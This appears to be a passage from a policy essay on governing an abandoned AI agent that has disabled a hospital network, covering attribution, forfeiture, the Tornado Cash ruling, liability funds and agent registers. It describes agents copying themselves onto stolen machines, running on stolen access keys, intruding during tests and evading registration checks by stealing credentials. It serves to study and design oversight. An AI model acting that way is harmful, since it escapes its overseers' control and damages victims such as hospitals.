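Suppose the hospital is treating patients again but has lost $80 million, and its investigators have still not found a sponsor. Journalists ask who did it, and ministers want to punish someone. The government cannot begin by naming a culprit, as governments usually do.

### The public statement

The government can accuse a state, warn about the tool the intruder used, or admit that it has found no sponsor.

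The United States named a state in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *FBI disrupts Flax Typhoon hacking tools used in global cyberattacks* (2026), the Justice Department said that the Flax Typhoon hackers worked for Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company with government contracts. The FBI seized seven domains the hackers had used. Prosecutors could name the company's tools, date its scan of a South Carolina power company to 2022, and build on a 2024 takedown. The hospital's government has no comparable evidence. If it wrongly accused one of the host states, it would probably lose that state's help, and the real operator would learn that investigators were looking elsewhere.

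An accusation can also affect who pays. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. An attack on one hospital network probably falls short of that, but an insurer with a broader exclusion could cite the government's accusation as a reason not to pay. The drug company Merck's insurers, for example, cited a war exclusion when they refused to pay for damage from NotPetya, malware that several governments attributed to Russia. A New Jersey appeals court did not rule against them until 2023, six years after the damage.

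The FBI's alert of 13 November 2026 named a tool, ARTEX, the hacking program that the key thieves had used. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the FBI blamed "a variety of malicious cyber actors". Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*, a Vietnamese news report, points out that the FBI named no government. The alert was still useful, because a hospital can act on it without knowing who is attacking. The FBI warned that some intruders had gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target, described the neglected systems they tended to enter through (such as supplier portals and old services), and listed security measures.

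People may infer an attacker's nationality from a warning about a tool. Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) reports that four days after the alert, the FBI blamed "cybercriminals and state-aligned hackers", still without naming a state. The security company CrowdStrike said, with only moderate confidence, that whoever attacked South Korean banks with ARTEX was probably a Chinese speaker after money. *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) quotes its reasons, which were the tool's Chinese origin and prompts written in Chinese. The tool's origin deserves little weight because anyone can download a copy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was less careful, saying that AI attacks all come from Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems*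 (2026), a weaker source than the others. The FBI had said only that Chinese models were the most common on attackers' ARTEX installations.

Attackers can also change tools. ARTEX already has renamed versions and a commercial edition, and Help Net Security lists four other frameworks that attackers use, including PentAGI and HexStrike AI. An alert about a tool can also make its developer look like the culprit. According to The Vanguard USA, ARTEX's developer denies responsibility for crimes others committed with it.

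The hospital's government should also distinguish the machines on which it has found the agent from those the agent merely contacted, because small differences in wording can confuse the two. Infosecurity Magazine writes that an attack on customers of the backup service ConnectWise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 further organisations. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that this was the number of organisations whose systems the attackers tried to sign in to, not the number they breached.

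The most accurate thing the hospital's government can say is that no sponsor was found, and this lets host states cooperate without seeming to confess. But many people will take "no sponsor found" to mean "nobody did it". The November rumour that a superintelligence had caused a series of outages suggests that some would readily supply a culprit of their own. A hidden sponsor would also learn from the statement how little investigators know, and may then falsely claim to have lost control of the agent.

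The government can make such a claim riskier by withholding details that only the real operator would know, such as the agent's original instructions or the date of the earliest copy. Police withhold details of a murder to test confessions. The government can also announce that it will check any claim of an accident against the claimant's launch and shutdown records. A suitable statement would be: "An AI agent disabled the hospital's network. We have not identified who launched it, and we have not ruled out a state, a company or a criminal group. The investigation continues."

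### Charging somebody whose name nobody knows

An indictment accuses somebody of a crime so that a court can try them and, if they are guilty, punish them. An AI agent cannot be the defendant because criminal law recognises only human beings and legal persons such as companies, so deleting the agent may be sensible but would not be a criminal sentence.

American federal rules allow an arrest warrant to describe a suspect instead of naming them, if the description identifies them "with reasonable certainty". Prosecutors in Wisconsin charged an unknown rapist by his DNA profile in 1999, mainly to stop the time limit for prosecution from running out, and Congress later allowed this for federal sexual offences. A hacker's online alias might be distinctive enough, but "whoever launched the agent" isn't, because it doesn't help anyone recognise the suspect. A cryptographic key that signed the agent's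 first instructions would be better evidence, although people can share or steal keys.

Civil courts are more flexible. In April 2011 the US Justice Department sued 13 "John Doe" defendants over Coreflood, a network of infected computers, and obtained an order that let it replace the controlling servers and send the malware a command to stop running. English courts allow similar claims against "persons unknown". In a 2019 case, an insurer paid hackers a ransom in bitcoin to free a client's computers, then traced most of the bitcoin to an account at a cryptocurrency exchange. The High Court froze it without knowing who the hackers were. The hospital could use the same procedure to freeze money or make an exchange disclose a customer's identity. These cases assume that a person is behind the malware, and that assumption also holds for an abandoned agent, because somebody launched it.

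### Taking the agent's money

A government can also proceed against property. In American civil forfeiture, the property itself is the defendant, which produces case names such as *United States v. 280 Virtual Currency Accounts*. If the hospital had paid the agent a ransom, the case would go roughly as follows:

1. Investigators trace the payment to a wallet and get a warrant to seize it.
2. Prosecutors file a complaint against the cryptocurrency and explain how it is connected to the crime.
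3. The government notifies anyone it knows to have an interest and can publish a notice online for at least 30 days.
4. Anyone who wants the money back must identify themselves and state their interest under penalty of perjury.
5. If nobody files a valid claim, the court can award the money to the government, which may return it to victims.

This works well against an absent operator, who must either reveal their name to investigators by claiming the wallet or lose it. The agent can't file a claim because it isn't a person.

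The government still needs control of the wallet. When the FBI recovered 63.7 bitcoins of the Colonial Pipeline ransom in 2021, it already had the private key, the secret number that authorises payments. An agent that spends its own money must have access to a key, so investigators who capture a running copy may find the key in its memory. Otherwise they must wait until the money reaches an exchange that obeys court orders.

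The main limitation is that there may be little money to recover. Agents that get their computing through stolen access keys don't need to hold money. If the wallet holds money from several thefts, the earlier victims may have better claims to it than the hospital.

### Tornado Cash and code that nobody controls

The US Treasury can impose sanctions without a trial, so they might seem to suit an ownerless agent better. It tried this against code that nobody controlled when it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. Users pay coins into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address. A cryptographic proof shows that they made a deposit without showing which one, so an observer can't easily link the two payments. Smart contracts, programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain, manage the pools.

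In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change or delete the main pool contracts. More than a thousand volunteers took part in the procedure. After that, nobody could switch the contracts off or prevent anyone from using them.

In August 2022 the Treasury added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use the service. The Treasury said that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, including more than $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Six users sued in Texas with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The district court judge ruled against them in 2023, accepting that the people behind Tornado Cash formed an association that the Treasury could sanction.

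The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision in November 2024. The Treasury had relied on a 1977 statute that lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The court reasoned as follows:

- Property, in its ordinary meaning, is something that somebody can own, and an owner can normally exclude other people from it.
- Nobody can exclude anyone from the unchangeable contracts, so nobody can own them.
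- The Treasury's own regulations define property to include contracts and services, but these programs are neither. A contract needs at least two parties, and code that runs by itself is a tool somebody might use to provide a service.
- The Treasury therefore had no power to block them.

The judges accepted that this left harmful technology outside the Treasury's reach, but said Congress would have to fix that. They also noted that the contracts had remained available to anyone with an internet connection throughout the sanctions. Their ruling did not cover contracts that somebody can still change.

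The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025, citing the new legal and policy questions the case had raised. The following month the district court declared the designation unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. The people involved could still be sanctioned and prosecuted. The Treasury had separately sanctioned one founder, Roman Semenov, and in August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions.

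An agent's wallet is much easier to sanction than the Tornado Cash contracts, because whoever has the key can spend the coins and keep others from doing so, which makes the coins property. The Treasury would still have to connect the coins to a foreign country or national. If nobody knows who launched the agent, that connection could be harder to prove than the coins' criminal origin, which forfeiture requires. An agent could also put its funds in an unchangeable contract that nobody controls. Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, the Treasury could not sanction the contract itself, though coins deposited in it might still have owners.

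The agent's **software** falls between the two. Unlike a contract that nobody can remove, each of the 40 copies sits on a machine whose owner can delete it and shut others out. But that owner is another victim, and sanctioning a victim's property would be perverse. The weights may be those of an open model that thousands of legitimate companies also use. Sanctioning the model would burden all of them and leave the copies running.

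Sanctions on an agent would affect only the people who deal with it. Exchanges might refuse its coins and cloud companies might close its accounts, which could be useful, but sanctions would also put unwilling recipients at risk. Soon after the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, somebody used it to send small amounts to the public wallets of celebrities, who couldn't refuse them, and the Treasury had to explain that it would not make such cases a priority. An agent could do the same to thousands of companies. The hospital's government would do better to seize any wallets it can find and keep sanctions for an operator it later identifies.

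### Who pays the hospital

Without a new scheme, the hospital, its insurer, its patients and perhaps the taxpayer pay for its $80 million loss. The main alternatives would treat that loss quite differently.

| Scheme | What the hospital must establish | Result if no operator is found |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for operators | Who launched the agent, and that it caused the loss | Nothing |
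| Strict liability for developers | Whose model the agent used, and that it caused the loss | Payment, if a court can reach a developer with enough money |
| Compulsory insurance for operators | Who launched the agent, or which policy covers it | Nothing, unless insurers also fund claims against unknown operators |
| Pooled fund | That an AI agent caused the loss | Payment up to a limit |
| The 2006 principles on allocation of loss | Which state the hazardous activity took place in | Little, unless the agent came from a known laboratory |

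#### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Common-law courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. If the rule also covered operators of AI agents, the hospital wouldn't have to prove that the student should have checked on the forgotten agent. But the hospital would still have to find the student, and the student couldn't pay $80 million.

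Developers are easier to find and usually richer. They are also better placed than a hospital to make models safer, and a developer that sells access can spread the cost of accidents across its customers. Strict liability would also avoid a difficult inquiry into fault. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) discusses a July 2026 statement in which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, found English private law generally able to deal with AI harm that nobody intended. The taskforce left open how liability works for agents that carry out long tasks alone, or when several suppliers' systems contribute to the damage. California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is instead based on poor conduct. It alleges that the company endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and misled people about safety.

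The case against strict liability for developers is strongest for open models. A company that gave away its weights has no customer to charge for the copy that reached the hospital, and would be paying for whatever strangers had done to it. Careful companies might stop releasing weights, while developers beyond the reach of the courts carried on. Blycha and colleagues object more broadly that strict liability will discourage the use of agents if companies can't manage or insure their exposure. That is a real drawback, but the rule is meant to discourage some uses, and an operator should probably not run an agent that can break into hospitals if nobody will insure it.

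Such a rule could still leave the hospital uncompensated, as the European Union's new Product Liability Directive shows. The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software, that they place on the market after 9 December 2026. Only natural persons can claim, so an injured patient could sue but the hospital couldn't recover its own losses. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and lawyers would argue about whether that covers model weights that a company publishes for free.

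#### Compulsory insurance

A government could require every operator of a capable agent to carry liability insurance, as drivers must. The insurer could then pay victims even if the student had no money. Insurers might also require spending limits and end dates before issuing a policy, which would prevent some agents from being abandoned.

Ordinary liability insurance won't pay for harm caused by an unidentified operator, but a body like Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau could pay the hospital. The Bureau uses a levy on insurers to compensate victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. EU rules for such bodies let countries restrict payments for property damage by unidentified vehicles, partly because people can easily blame a scratch on a driver who left. A hospital could similarly blame an ordinary computer failure on a vanished agent, so the body would need access to the hospital's logs.

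Agents are harder to insure than cars because they can cause so much damage at once. Copies of one agent could exploit the same weakness in a hundred hospitals within a day. Insurers would respond with high premiums, low coverage limits or both.

#### A fund on the oil-pollution model

The 1967 *Torrey Canyon* oil spill led governments to create a fund that can pay even when the polluter isn't identified. Under the current system, the owner of an oil tanker is strictly liable up to a limit that depends on the ship's size, and larger tankers must be insured. The international fund pays if the damage exceeds that limit or if the owner is exempt or can't pay. Total compensation, including the owner's share, is capped at 203 million special drawing rights, an accounting unit worth somewhat more than a US dollar. States can join a supplementary fund that raises the cap to 750 million. Companies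 that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year provide the money.

The fund also pays for "mystery spills". Claimants must prove that the oil came from a type of ship the treaty covers, but they don't have to identify the ship. In 2021, after tar washed up along Israel's coast, the fund's member states agreed to treat it as a mystery spill. If governments created a similar fund for AI agents, the hospital would have to show that an agent had caused its loss, which its investigators can do, but it wouldn't have to find the operator. The fund could take over the hospital's legal claim and recover its payment if the operator turned up later.

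AI developers and large buyers of computing power could pay the levy. As an illustration, if 25 incidents a year each caused $80 million in losses, the fund would need $2 billion a year, or 0.5 per cent of revenue for contributors that together earned $400 billion a year. The limit per incident matters as much as the levy. If the fund paid up to $200 million for all the damage one agent did, the hospital would recover all its losses if it were the only victim, but only $2 million if it were one of 100 hospitals with equal losses.

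A fund for agents would also be harder to limit than an oil fund, because a ship is easy to distinguish from a factory, whereas human criminals use AI agents too. If the fund paid for every intrusion that involved an agent and had no known culprit, it could end up paying for much of ordinary cybercrime. A hospital attacked by an unknown person without an agent would receive nothing, even if its patients suffered just as much. Limiting the fund to agents that nobody directed would be worse, since a hospital would have to prove that nobody was directing the agent, which its investigators can't do. It would be better to limit the fund by the kind of harm, such as injury to patients or the loss of an essential service. Some victims of ordinary cybercrime would then be paid, but that seems easier to defend than making payment depend on whether an unknown operator was still watching the agent.

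Contributors might also become careless if they all shared the cost of one another's accidents, and hospitals might spend less on security. The fund could charge a developer more after its own agents escaped, and make each hospital bear the first part of any loss. The oil fund doesn't pay if it can prove that a spill resulted from war. An agent fund with the same rule could not refuse to pay the hospital merely because it suspected that a state was responsible.

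#### The 2006 principles on allocation of loss

In 2006 the International Law Commission adopted non-binding principles on who should bear the loss when a lawful but hazardous activity in one country harms people in another. The principles combine most of the schemes above. Under them, the state where the activity takes place should ensure that victims receive prompt and adequate compensation. It should make the operator, or another suitable person, liable without proof of fault, and require insurance or another financial guarantee. Where appropriate, it should also require an industry fund. If these measures are insufficient, it should ensure that more money is available.

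Like the Commission's articles on preventing harm, these principles work best for an agent that escaped from a laboratory, because the hospital's government could ask the laboratory's home state what insurance it had required and who would pay for losses the insurance didn't cover. They fit the hospital's situation badly because the Commission defines the operator as whoever was "in command or control of the activity" when the incident occurred, and nobody commands or controls an abandoned agent. A lawyer could argue that the activity was releasing the agent, which its launcher did control, or that another person should be liable. The hospital would still need to know where the release happened, and the locations of the captured machines don't show that.

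A fund is therefore the only one of these schemes that would reliably pay the hospital while the operator remains unknown. No such fund exists, so the hospital's government should be ready to cover urgent costs and try to recover them later.

### Registering agents before anything goes wrong

Several proposals would instead assign each agent a responsible person before it starts. Blycha and colleagues want governments to require independent registers that tie each agent to an identified person or company. Each entry would record who created the agent and what authority it has. Before dealing with an agent, another organisation's systems would check for a credential linked to its entry and refuse any agent without one. If a registered agent copied itself, the copy would need its own entry under the original's, so that the same person or company answered for both.

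A "call-home clause" would directly help with abandoned agents by requiring each agent to contact its register's control system at set intervals. An agent that missed too many check-ins would lose its authority, and systems that check credentials would stop dealing with it. A forgotten agent could keep calling home, so the clause would work better if a human also had to renew the authority from time to time.

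Blycha and colleagues describe a proposal by the law professor Kevin Werbach to register agents in three tiers. The basic tier gives the agent an identifier. The standard tier also records its function, its permissions and the company responsible for deploying it, in return for some legal protection. The full tier adds a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims against the agent. A bond would be especially useful after an operator abandons an agent, because the money would still be available. But a $100,000 bond would cover little of an $80 million loss, and a bond large enough to cover a hospital's losses would exclude most small operators.

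Existing registers do much less. The EU requires providers to register certain high-risk AI systems before selling or using them, but Blycha and colleagues think most agents fall outside this requirement. Vietnam has drafted a law that would link a program's electronic identity to its owner or lawful manager. Nobody yet knows how well a full register would work, and a simulation of how far harm falls as more agents register is still under way.

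### Legal status for agents without owners

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving some agents a limited legal status so that courts can act against them directly. The paper argues that requiring an owner probably won't be enough, because an owner can die or hide behind shell companies while the agent continues to earn money and pay for its servers. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that society can separate, so an agent could be open to lawsuits and penalties without having a vote or being conscious.

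Leibo and colleagues base their proposal on the arrest of ships. If a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hard to identify, a court can hold the ship and, if nobody comes to defend it, sell it to pay the claim. A court could similarly seize an agent's working capital or order its software "arrested". The proposal would also give each agent a stable identity to which a court can attach obligations.

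This might work well for an agent with assets and something to lose. Their example is an agent that people trust to settle disputes and that keeps running after its owner dies. The agent in the hospital runs on stolen machines and may own nothing. A ship is valuable and can't copy itself, but if a court "arrested" one copy of this agent, 39 others could continue, and nobody would pay much for the software at auction. Civil forfeiture already lets a government take any money the agent has without making the agent a legal person.

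Legal status could also make matters worse by helping operators avoid liability. An operator might give a risky agent $1,000, register it as a legal person, and argue that the hospital should sue the agent. Courts already deal with underfunded companies set up to shield their owners in a similar way, but they don't always catch them. Any legal status for agents should therefore add a defendant without releasing the people who launched or profited from the agent.

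### The agents that would never register

The obvious objection to registration is that dangerous agents would go unregistered. A criminal won't register an agent built to attack hospitals, and an agent that copies itself onto stolen machines won't register the copies. On this view, honest companies would bear the cost of registration and hospitals would be no safer.

Blycha and colleagues accept that registration doesn't stop an agent from breaking into a device. They reply that an unregistered agent would have fewer places to obtain money, data and computing power as more organisations refused to deal with it. This is less helpful than it sounds, because an agent needs only one organisation to accept it. If a share *r* of providers check registration and an agent can try *n* of them independently, the chance that at least one doesn't check is

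1 − *r*ⁿ.

If 90 per cent of providers check credentials and the agent can try 20, it has an 88 per cent chance of finding one that doesn't. Even if 99 per cent check, it has an 18 per cent chance. Checks would have to be nearly universal to deny a persistent agent resources. An agent that steals all its resources might never present a credential, or might steal a registered agent's credential. Blycha and colleagues suggest locking credentials into special hardware so that an intruder can't copy them to another machine. They acknowledge that this wouldn't stop an agent from running its model on a captured machine's processor.

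Many troublesome agents began with lawful operators who could have registered them. The companies behind the 2026 test intrusions could have done so beforehand, as could a student who later forgets about an agent. If the hospital's agent had been registered before it was abandoned, investigators could have started with the name of whoever registered it. Hugging Face might have learned within hours that its intruder belonged to OpenAI, if the register had covered internal tests and the agents' traffic had carried a credential.

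Compulsory registration would also give authorities and cloud companies a simpler reason to act. Police can tow an unregistered car without proving that its driver meant to hurt anyone. Similarly, a cloud company could suspend an unregistered agent before it attacked anyone, although the company would have to recognise the software as an agent.

Registration could also help fund compensation for harm done by unregistered agents, because the government could use the register to collect a levy from operators. Operators who register would then pay for harm done by other people's agents, as insured drivers already pay for hit-and-run accidents. They may think this unfair, but at present the hospital that was attacked pays, even though it ran no agent.
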